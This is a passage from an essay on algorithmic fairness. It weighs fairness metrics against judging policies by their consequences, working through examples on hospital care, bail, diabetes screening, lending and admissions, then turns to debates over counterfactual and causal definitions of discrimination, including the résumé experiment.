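The hospital study also illustrates why Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept metrics as diagnostics but not as constraints. Enforcing demographic parity would have reduced the share of Black patients. Raising Black patients' scores until Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill would have closed the measured gap, but the algorithm would still have overlooked sick White patients who received little care. Changing what the algorithm predicts could help those patients too.

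Yeom and Tschantz take the same position and deliberately offer no method for removing disparity amplification from a model. They say removing it would treat "the symptom rather than the cause". The cause might be a faulty learning algorithm, misleading records or a lack of useful information, and each needs a different remedy. Other researchers object to enforcing fairness metrics because doing so can harm the people it should protect. Narayanan has since become more critical of quantitative methods in general.

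Diagnosis and enforcement are hard to separate completely, though. The researchers and the manufacturer judged their new target by how much it reduced the excess illness among Black patients, so they also used the metric as a goal. This seems reasonable, because the metric was close to the programme's purpose. An institution can also ignore a diagnosis if it has no duty to respond. Disparate impact law offers a compromise, since it can require an employer to respond to a low impact ratio without dictating its selection rates.

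Recent defenders of metrics argue that measurement is not enough. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, want better metrics, especially ones that handle several characteristics at once, such as race and sex. They report that other computer scientists have told them that the mathematics matters far more than the social considerations, which are not a computer scientist's job. Bian and You strongly disagree. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes first ruling out any use of AI that violates minimum rights, then comparing the remaining options on fairness or performance.

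### How far this answers the critics

Formalisation can reveal political choices. The developers of the hospital algorithm had to name a target, so outsiders could identify it, criticise it and suggest another. But people may not debate an assumption just because it is written down. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The evaluators shared the developers' assumption that cost was the right target, so their tests could not expose it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had records that companies usually keep private.

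The two worldviews also leave open who should choose between them. In their 2021 revision, Friedler and colleagues recommended that experts in the field and the people affected make the value judgements. An institution has to share some of its power to give affected people a real say, and it can refuse however clearly a designer states the assumptions.

The reply is weaker against the structural criticism. Obermeyer and colleagues measured an effect of unequal health care, but changing what the algorithm predicts does not make the care equal. In their experiments, they also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of places, without considering whether the hospital should offer more.

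Information from an allocation system can sometimes help increase the supply of what it allocates. Abebe and colleagues give the example of Los Angeles, which ranks homeless people to decide who gets its limited housing. A better ranking alone would only change which people go without a home. But the mayor's January 2016 homelessness strategy benefited from this system, and policy changes then increased funding for low-income housing and homelessness services.

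## The argument for judging policies by their consequences, 2018–2024

Obermeyer and colleagues judged their alternative hospital algorithms by which patients would get help. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel had already proposed judging decision systems by their results in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which they expanded with three colleagues in 2023. They argue that an institution should work out the costs and benefits of the policies open to it and choose among them on that basis. Equalizing error rates or selection rates can produce worse results, sometimes for the very group that needs protection. A 2019 bill in Idaho would have made equal error rates across groups a legal requirement for pretrial risk tools, but it did not pass.

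### Why one standard produces unequal error rates

The argument starts from risk distributions, meaning how many members of each group face each level of risk. Suppose that the invented court tool estimated everyone's risk exactly, and that the two groups looked like this:

| Chance of missing court | People in Group 1 | People in Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 200 |
| 40% | 500 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 800 |

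The court flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. In Group 1, 200 of the 500 flagged people come to court, as do 300 of the unflagged. The false positive rate is the share of people who come to court that were flagged, so it is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In Group 2 it is 80 out of 800, or 10%. These are the tool's original error rates. A fourfold gap in false positive rates can therefore arise even if every risk estimate is right and the court applies the same cut-off to everybody.

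The gap also depends on people who are far from the cut-off. If the police arrested another 500 members of Group 1 who were certain to come to court, the court would flag none of them. But the number of people in Group 1 who come to court would double, so the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%. Economists and statisticians call this problem inframarginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off, but error rates also count everyone else.

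In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel proposed instead estimating risk as accurately as possible and treating similarly risky people similarly. This resembles Dwork and colleagues' similarity rule, with similarity measured by risk, except that it allows a sharp cut-off.

### Screening for diabetes

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses diabetes screening to show what equal rates can cost. Let c be the cost of a blood test, including the patient's time and discomfort, and b the benefit of early treatment for someone who has the disease. Testing a person with risk r brings an expected net benefit of rb − c, so the test is worthwhile when:

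r > c/b

If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should test everyone with a risk above 2%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used a recommended cut-off of 1.5%, which implies a benefit about 67 times the cost. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
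| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Have a risk above 1.5%, so should have the test | 81% | 69% |
| Would have the test, among people without diabetes (false positive rate) | 79% | 67% |
| Cut-off that would test 75% of the group | 2.2% | 1% |

Using one cut-off for everyone violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Health services could achieve demographic parity with the cut-offs in the last row, but Asian Americans with a risk of 2% would then miss a test they should have, and White Americans with a risk of 1.2% would have one they do not need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that for almost every set of smoothly spread risk distributions, the best policy for patients violates both conditions. "Almost every" is used here in the technical sense that exceptions exist, but a tiny change in the distributions is enough to eliminate them.

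Ignoring race would not help these patients either. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than White Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a race-blind cut-off of 1.5% estimated risk works like a cut-off of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. COMPAS has a similar problem with sex, since about 55% of women with a score of seven in Broward County reoffended, compared with 65% of men. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that leaving out race or sex may still be worthwhile, for example if race-specific medical scores encourage false beliefs about innate differences.

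Diabetes is a favourable example for their argument, because patients and health planners want the same thing and nobody loses a test when someone else has one. A bail defendant, by contrast, gains nothing from being in jail, however accurate the forecast, so a cut-off for detention takes away one person's freedom to benefit others. Departing from the "best" cut-off then harms some people and helps others, so the claim that it harms everyone no longer applies.

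### College admissions and Pareto dominance

Colleges also face conflicts of interest, because they cannot admit everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an admissions committee whose members all want well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group, but disagree about how to balance these goals. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, had expressed such preferences as a formula:

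value of admitting someone = chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the person is from the disadvantaged group

A member whose λ is 0.1 values a disadvantaged applicant with a 60% chance of graduating as much as one who is not disadvantaged and has a 70% chance. Darlington used a number, k, in much the same way in 1971.

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy, using no more places, is better according to every value function under consideration. For example, suppose one policy would produce 600 graduates and admit 150 disadvantaged students, and another would produce 610 graduates and admit 160. Every member would prefer the second, whatever their λ.

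Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants for 250,000 places at a college. They tested five fairness definitions that consider what would have happened under a different decision or if an applicant had been of a different race. One is a version of equalised odds based on whether applicants would graduate if admitted. Under each definition, the college could have admitted a better-prepared class with more disadvantaged students if it had dropped the definition. Two of the definitions allowed only a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance.

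An efficient admissions policy can rarely satisfy equalised odds. All the committee members prefer a stronger applicant to a weaker one from the same group, so an efficient policy has a cut-off in each group. With two groups, the college has only two cut-offs to set, and they can rarely meet three conditions, one imposed by the number of places and two by equalised odds. To satisfy equalised odds, the college therefore usually has to admit some weaker applicants ahead of stronger ones from the same group. If it reversed those choices, it would gain better-prepared students, and it could give up part of that gain to admit a larger number of disadvantaged students.

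The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The value functions agree on whether admitting a given applicant is worthwhile at all, and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can differ only in how they compare applicants from different groups.
- Each group includes applicants worth admitting.
- Applicants' values are spread smoothly, without large numbers of exact ties.
- The result covers almost every distribution of applicants and outcomes, in the same technical sense as before.

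The assumption about rankings leaves out a common kind of disagreement. One member may trust test scores, while another thinks the scores underestimate pupils from poor schools. They would rank applicants from the same group differently, so the theorem would not apply to them.

When places are limited, the theorem also does not cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates. Each adds only one condition, which two cut-offs can often meet. A college that admits equal shares of each group may therefore have an efficient policy, in which case its critics have to argue about goals. The better alternatives also face a legal obstacle, because they usually need a different cut-off for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

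Corbett-Davies and colleagues used an artificial copy of Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data to test ways to fill about 1,000 places in a care programme. Choosing the patients most likely to have high costs enrolled 205 Black patients, and 758 of all enrolled patients had high costs. Requiring equal false negative rates reduced these figures to 113 and 747. Black patients in the data were more likely to have high costs, so the original rule missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them, and equalising the rates meant setting a higher threshold for Black patients. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates also reduced the number of Black patients enrolled.

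Among women aged 25 to 34, however, all three parity rules would have admitted more Black patients. A rule's effect therefore depends on who is in the pool, which is a good reason to calculate it before imposing the rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that even in this group, there is no particular reason to prefer the policy with equal rates to other ways of balancing the two goals.

### Coins in two rooms

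None of this requires unequal base rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who are each randomly assigned a coin and then one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In Room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance and eight have coins with a 0.125 chance. In Room B, ten have coins with a 0.6 chance and ten have coins with a 0.4 chance. The predictor predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 0.5, and no other method can be expected to do better.

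Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| Wrongly predicted heads (false positive rate) | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Wrongly predicted tails (false negative rate) | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
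| All wrong predictions | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

The predictor makes more errors in Room B because the coins there are harder to predict. Of the 11 statistical criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration. It violates the other ten, including demographic parity, since it predicts heads for 60% of Room A and 50% of Room B. Yet it does not treat anyone differently because of their room, so Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

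Hedden argues that the example would involve no unfairness based on room membership even if the predictions determined payments to the people in the rooms. This answers the objection that nothing can be unfair here because nothing happens to them. The more important difference is that race, unlike room membership, has a history of oppression and affects people's lives. Hedden accepts this, and also accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness. The example disproves only the general claim that a fair predictor must have equal rates.

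Courts also have no labels to read. They estimate a defendant's risk from other people's records and have to decide which facts to use. A reply to Hedden on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website agrees that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that they remain relevant and may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

Calibration, the one criterion left, gives people little protection. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could use them to refuse reliable Black borrowers who lived in high-risk areas. Carelessness can do similar damage. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues added random errors to Asian patients' age and body mass index. The scores were still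 calibrated, but the share of Asian patients above the cut-off rose from 81% to 97%, so many would have had unnecessary tests.

### Why error rates may still matter

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives calibration a smaller role than Hedden does. A calibrated score means the same thing for every group, so a judge knows what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge then does. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (45% ÷ 28%) and 0.5 for White defendants (23% ÷ 48%).

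A difference like this could mean that a tool applies a different standard to each group. Suppose juries could convict White defendants only if sure beyond reasonable doubt, but could convict Black defendants who were more likely guilty than not. Black defendants would then face more wrongful convictions for each wrongful acquittal. But the ratios can also differ under a single standard, as in the invented court, which has ratios of 1 and 0.25 with the same cut-off for both groups.

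Hellman thinks a gap in error rates still gives two reasons for caution when a group has suffered discrimination. First, the records may be wrong, and the gap is a reason to spend more on checking them. Second, the records may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If Black pupils left school early because their schools were inferior, a court that counts lack of education as a sign of risk uses that injustice as grounds for treating them worse now. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". Unequal base rates alone would justify the same two worries, but Hellman argues that error rates show how the difference affects people.

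Hellman and Hedden can therefore both be right about the coins. The rooms also have unequal ratios, but they have no history that would make the gap suspicious.

Hellman's disagreement with people who judge policies by their consequences is harder to resolve. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board concerned only with preventing crime would use this information, while Hellman sees a reason to hesitate even if it is accurate. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed judging criminal justice tools by whether they bring a racial minority as a whole more benefit than harm. His test would count effects on crime victims as well, because much violent crime occurs between people of the same race. Hellman replies that a benefit to other Black people does not make up for unfairness to the Black defendants whom the tool scores. A calculation of total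 benefits and harms leaves out this unfairness unless fairness is given its own weight.

### What happens after the loan

The calculations so far end with a single decision or prediction. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) studied how a loan affects a borrower's later credit score. Hardt, a co-author, had helped propose equal opportunity two years earlier.

Take some invented figures. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying, the expected change is:

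0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = 45 − 60 = −15 points

Lending raises borrowers' credit scores on average only if their chance of repaying is above two in three. Below that, it lowers their scores on average and makes their next loan harder to get. Lenders may need a higher chance of repayment to make a profit, say 80%.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender approves 80% of applicants from another group.

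| Lending rule | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Expected change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's most profitable cut-off | 20 | +10.5 |
| Lend to everyone who gains on average | 40 | +12 |
| Demographic parity with the other group | 80 | −3 |

Relaxing the lender's standard a little helps the group, but relaxing it enough to reach parity lowers the group's average score. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody can foresee the effect of imposing a fairness criterion without a careful model of what happens later. Their argument does not support leaving lenders alone, because they also describe a rule, like the one in the middle row, that gives the group more loans than the lender would choose, at some cost in profit, but avoids lending to people who are unlikely to benefit.

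Liu and colleagues' model assumes that being refused a loan does not change a person's score on average, so the harm of refusal appears only as a growing gap between groups. They acknowledge that this assumption would not suit cases where refusal seriously damages someone's prospects. A credit score is also a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. A borrower who used a loan to keep a car running, and so kept a job, may be better off even after a default. Narayanan argues more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes".

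### Merit, welfare and power

Corbett-Davies and colleagues mostly take an institution's goals as given. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the usual fairness metrics also do this, and that this makes them a poor guide to inequality. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy 2024) develops an argument that Kasy and Rediet Abebe first made in 2021.

In one of Kasy's examples, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees likely to add most to profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to look after elderly relatives, which may leave them less time to work outside normal hours. An economist testifies that the company does not discriminate, since the algorithm maximises profit. In another, a university admits minority students with lower predicted grades, and an auditor calls the system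 biased against a White applicant. In both cases, the more unequal result passes the standard test.

Kasy traces this to the way economists test for discrimination. Suppose an employer knows only applicants' sex, and the women it hires contribute more to profits on average than the men. The employer could then earn more by hiring more women and fewer men. Such a difference violates predictive parity, so the metric treats a failure to maximise profit as unfairness. Unequal treatment that increases profit counts as merit-based and passes the test.

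The criticism also applies to equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues thought it an advantage that a perfectly accurate tool always satisfies their criterion. A company with such a tool could hire only the most profitable applicants and still satisfy it, however unequal the result. Demographic parity is an exception because it ignores merit. Kasy's two cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate what the metrics allow but are not evidence that people accept inequality because a system has passed a test.

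Kasy would instead estimate how each decision changes the welfare of the people it affects, and give more weight to those who are worse off. A promotion raises an employee's income and status, and these gains count even if promoting someone else would have been slightly more profitable. This approach also covers inequality within groups. A company could promote equal shares of its Black and White staff and still leave a wide gap between the people it promotes and everyone else. Kasy still finds measures of bias useful, because bias is one cause of unequal welfare and a possible place to intervene.

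Kasy's approach and that of Corbett-Davies and colleagues would give much the same answer for diabetes screening, because a good policy for the health service is also good for patients. The approaches may differ over jobs and loans, where an institution can gain at the expense of the people it rejects. Kasy and Abebe therefore also wanted to examine the distribution of power, including who chooses an algorithm's objective.

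### What a calculation of consequences still needs

Judging policies by their consequences still requires a target variable. The high-cost patients in the care programme example are not necessarily the sickest, as Obermeyer and colleagues had shown. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest going further by ranking patients by how much the programme would improve their health. But a hospital cannot observe the same patient both with and without the programme, so it has to estimate the difference.

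Castro, in *Just Machines*, gives an example from schools. A district hires teachers from the colleges whose past graduates raised pupils' test scores the most. If minority teachers tend to work in underfunded schools, where scores are hard to raise, the colleges they attended will look worse. The district may apply its rule impartially to every applicant and still treat minority teachers unfairly. A calculation that counted higher test scores as the benefit would have the same flaw.

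The calculation also needs a utility function, which states how good or bad each result is. This can expose political judgements that a comparison of error rates leaves out. Suppose a court detains people to prevent missed dates. Let h be the harm of detaining someone and m the harm of a missed date. If detention always prevents the missed date, it is worthwhile only when rm > h, which means:

r > h/m

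A court that detains everyone whose risk of missing a court date is above 50% is therefore acting as if a missed date were twice as bad as a stay in jail. For someone who thinks jail is worse, the cut-off is above 100%, so the court should detain nobody to prevent missed dates. The calculation, like Petersen and Novick's 1976 method, can also compare detention with alternatives such as text reminders.

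As with that method, somebody still has to choose the values. Someone who believes that the state may never jail people because of a forecast will reject the calculation whatever its result. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that people may favour a fair process on principle, and that judging policies by their consequences is harder to do on a large scale than applying a standard test. That difficulty is a practical argument for metrics. An outside auditor can calculate selection rates without agreeing with a company about anything else. If the company may choose its own utility function, it can justify almost any disparity.

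*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) suggests that statisticians set out the costs and benefits of a decision and how they are distributed, while discussions of ethics, law or policy settle how they should be distributed. This division of work is useful but incomplete, because statisticians need to know which costs and benefits to count before they can start.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare designing an algorithm to making legislation, and suggest adapting democratic procedures to it. They cite surveys that asked a diverse sample of Americans how to balance competing goals in programmes that use algorithms to allocate public benefits. A county could run a similar survey before setting a bail cut-off, though it would have to decide how much weight to give the people most likely to be jailed. Private lenders and employers usually choose their own objectives, and the applicants they reject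 have no say in them.

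## Whether race and sex can be treated as variables in an equation, 2017–2022

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proved that a metric that uses only group, score and outcome cannot distinguish between some very different causes of a gap between groups. From 2017, several teams of computer scientists therefore tried to define fairness in terms of causes, asking whether a person's race or sex had affected a decision, and by what route.

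Their standard example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In a 1970s study, its graduate programmes had admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But within departments, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain that women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, separate two possible influences of sex on admission:

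Sex → department → admission

Sex → admission

The upper line shows an indirect effect and the lower line shows a direct effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of these diagrams, treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. A comparison of overall admission rates combines the direct and indirect effects.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. One of their examples is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents:

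Race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars, so the colour of a car helps to predict accidents. Members of one race also buy red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer can see the colour of a car but not how aggressive its driver is.

Suppose that a driver's liking for red cars, in points, equals their aggressiveness plus two extra points for members of Group 1. A driver from Group 1 has five points. The test of fairness then has three steps:

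1. Work out the hidden factor from the records. This driver's aggressiveness is 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the driver's group and leave the hidden factor alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. As a member of Group 2, the driver would have three points.

An insurer that charges $100 a point would lower a Group 1 driver's price from $500 to $300 if the driver were not in that group. The price is therefore unfair under the test, although the insurer never looked at anyone's race. To pass, the insurer has to use race by first subtracting two points from everyone in Group 1, so that the driver pays $300 either way.

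In symbols, let A be a person's group, X their other records and Ŷ the prediction. For people in group a with records x, and for any other group a′:

P(Ŷ = y if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same people, whereas the usual metrics compare different people in different groups.

A developer can always satisfy this condition by using only information that race and sex do not affect, but there is often very little of it. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, and believed that race and sex had influenced the students' entrance test scores, their earlier grades and the first-year grades themselves. They therefore assumed a hidden trait, "knowledge", that affects all three and has the same distribution whatever a student's race or sex. The typical error was 0.929 when they predicted from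 estimated knowledge, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data. The difference is small, and it may not mean the predictions were worse if the grades are as biased as they thought.

The result depends on the assumption about knowledge, which is close to the "we're all equal" worldview that Friedler and colleagues had described a year earlier. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even data from experiments on every variable generally cannot refute assumptions of this kind, and they call such models provisional.

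Researchers also dispute how much the causal model adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had found that parity follows if the records reveal the hidden factors exactly, as in the insurance example, but not in general. Nilforoshan and colleagues objected separately that causal criteria usually produce policies that everyone involved would want to replace. The critics discussed below had a more basic complaint, about what it means to change someone's race or sex in an equation.

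### The résumé experiment

The best-known attempt to measure an effect of race is much older than counterfactual fairness. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) describes an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer four résumés and randomly chose two to have Black-sounding names and two to have White-sounding names. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black babies, because many people did not hear them as Black names.

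| | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés sent | 2,435 | 2,435 |
| Callbacks, all résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Callbacks, weaker résumés | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Callbacks, stronger résumés | 10.8% | 6.7% |

Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, roughly the same increase as eight extra years of work experience would bring. A stronger résumé increased callbacks for applicants with White-sounding names, but the increase for those with Black-sounding names was too small to be statistically significant. Most employers called nobody back, while about 8% favoured applicants with White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured those with Black-sounding names.

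In this experiment, "the effect of race" means only the difference in callbacks that results from changing the name on a résumé and nothing else. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. The experiment measured neither the effect of race on a person's chances of acquiring a good résumé nor the disadvantage that builds up over time.

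Counterfactual fairness allows other facts about a person to change along with their race. In the insurance example, the driver's car may change, while in the experiment the applicant's schools and jobs stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that anyone who asks what would have happened if a person had been of another race must first choose which imaginary world to consider. They also doubt that social categories can usually be changed in this way.

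### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, had made the fullest case for that doubt. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes the title from a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a White man. The article criticises the idea that discrimination is whatever difference race makes when all else is equal. The objection goes as follows:

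1. To isolate the effect of race, a researcher has to change a person's race and leave the rest of the person as they were.
2. This makes sense only if race is a separate trait, like skin colour, that could change on its own.
3. But most scholars believe that race is socially constructed. Slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories, and gave skin colour and names their significance.
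4. If so, unequal schooling, neighbourhoods and treatment are part of what race is.
5. Holding these fixed while switching race therefore removes much of what the researcher set out to study. What is left is a reaction to a marker, similar to a dislike of freckles.

This can affect a statistic. For example, a hypothetical employer hires 60% of applicants from School A and 20% of applicants from School B, regardless of race.

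| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| From School A | 80 | 20 |
| From School B | 20 | 80 |
| Hired from School A | 48 | 12 |
| Hired from School B | 4 | 16 |
| Hired in total | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The gap is 24 percentage points. An analyst who compares only applicants from the same school finds no gap and reports that race has no direct effect. But if Black pupils attend School B because of segregation, this comparison leaves out one of the main things that being Black means in that town.

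The analyst has still learned that the employer does not prefer a White graduate of School B to a Black one, which is useful to someone who suspects its managers of prejudice. But this finding does not rule out discrimination. Under *Griggs*, the workers could still challenge the preference for School A as a neutral-looking practice with unequal effects. Kohler-Hausmann goes further and denies that the preference is neutral, which undermines the usual legal distinction between treating people differently because of race and using a neutral rule that affects races unequally.

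Statisticians had long objected that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann thinks researchers can get around that practical problem by varying a name or a photograph. She sees a deeper difficulty in that "discrimination" is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, which both describes an act and judges it. In another of the article's examples, an anthropologist visits an island where commoners step off the pavement when Royals approach. The anthropologist has to know what Royals are on that island to recognise this as deference, rather than just people changing course, and to object to it.

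On this view, the résumé experiment is good evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that Black and White applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same response, rather than because it isolates race. In general, detecting discrimination requires both an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment. Kohler-Hausmann deliberately supplies neither, so the article explains what a court is arguing about but not how it should decide.

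### Freckles, earlobes and mathematics

Lily Hu, who had written *The Myth in the Methodology* with Green, developed the argument in two essays for the online magazine Phenomenal World. In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), she asks why researchers compare the names Greg and Jamal but not Katie and Claire. If discrimination were just an irrational response to an irrelevant detail, she argues, a gap between Katies and Claires would be at least as interesting. Researchers don't look for one because no history of subordination separates the two names.

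Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then applied the argument to sex. Causal diagrams rely on the assumption of modularity, that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. In the Berkeley diagram, this lets an analyst ask how sex would affect admission if men and women chose departments the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that seeing mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in society. If as many women as men applied to study mathematics, sex would mean something different, and there would be no reason to expect the arrow from sex to admission to stay the same.

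They use Catholicism as an example. Believing in the resurrection and going to Mass on Sunday are part of what it is to be Catholic, rather than effects of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. A modular diagram would let an analyst send every Catholic to a Saturday service at a Jewish temple and assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects.

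Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contrast sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be unkind and irrational, but it would not be the kind of discrimination that worries people about sex. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a direct effect of sex is objectionable because of the supposed effects of sex, so an analysis that removes those effects cannot explain what is wrong.

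This objection is more convincing about whole societies than about single decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can easily describe a Catholic who never goes to Mass and see how an employer responds. One unusual applicant does not change what Catholicism means, and that test may be all an investigator needs to check one employer. The objection is much stronger when an analyst imagines equal schools or equal careers for everyone and assumes that race or sex would otherwise work as it does now.

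### Measuring a signal

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two common answers from defenders of causal methods. Researchers can say that they are changing a decision-maker's perception of race, not race itself, or they can divide race into components and study each separately. Kusner and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2017. They called it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes, and described changing race in an equation as shorthand for many more specific changes, such as randomising names.

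Treating perceived race as the variable works well for the résumé experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan could count callbacks without a theory of race, as long as they knew which names employers would perceive as Black. An employer cannot dismiss the difference in callbacks by arguing that race is too complicated to be a variable.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond by asking what an employer perceives. Other studies have found that Black-sounding names lead people to make assumptions about income and criminal records. A researcher has to decide whether these assumptions are part of perceiving race or a separate influence to remove. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, used the education of mothers who had chosen each name to check whether employers were reacting to social class, and found little sign that they were.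 If they had found that employers inferred poverty from the name Lakisha, some readers would have said the experiment had measured class instead of race, while others would have said that assuming a Black woman is poor is a typical form of racial discrimination.

Perceived race can also change how people interpret someone's behaviour. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches, where observers watch a woman wave a stick and move her lips. If she has warts and a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell, and otherwise they see someone talking to herself. In an experiment they cite, people were more likely to regard a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. Researchers who compare prosecutors' treatment of Black and White suspects for "the same behaviour" therefore have to say whether they mean the same movements or the same behaviour as the prosecutor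 understood it.

None of this changes the callback figures, because a researcher can measure the effect of a name without settling what race is. But the researcher needs a view about race to call the result "the effect of race", and a view about fairness to call it discrimination. Hardly anyone disputes those views in the résumé experiment. They matter more when researchers adjust police or court records for income and past convictions, because the adjustment can make a gap disappear, as comparing applicants from the same school did.

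### Deciding which influences are unfair

Path-specific methods let an analyst choose which arrows in a causal diagram to treat as unfair and remove only their influence. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues applied this idea to an adapted version of the Berkeley case. They judged it acceptable that more women than men were rejected if the reason was the courses women chose, because applicants controlled that choice. A direct effect of sex on admission would still be unfair.

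The same approach gives two answers for the invented employer. Two people can agree on the diagram and every number in the table, yet one will find no unfair gap because they think the route from race through school to hiring is fair, while the other will count all 24 points as unfair because they think it isn't. The arithmetic at Berkeley is similar, but many people who would excuse a gap that came from choosing a department would not excuse one that came from segregated schools. Others would ask why women chose those departments.

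Labelling the routes is also not enough. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu imagines Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at the mostly Black Pomona High School. Suppose that everyone agrees to remove the influence of race on his grades. An employer then has to decide which White applicant to compare him with:

| White counterpart | Grade average | What the comparison allows for |
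|---|---|---|
| Greg at the same school | 3.7 | Nothing except the name |
| Greg at the same school | 3.9 | The gap between Black and White pupils at that school |
| Greg at a mostly White school nearby | 3.82 | The gap between Black and White pupils nationally |

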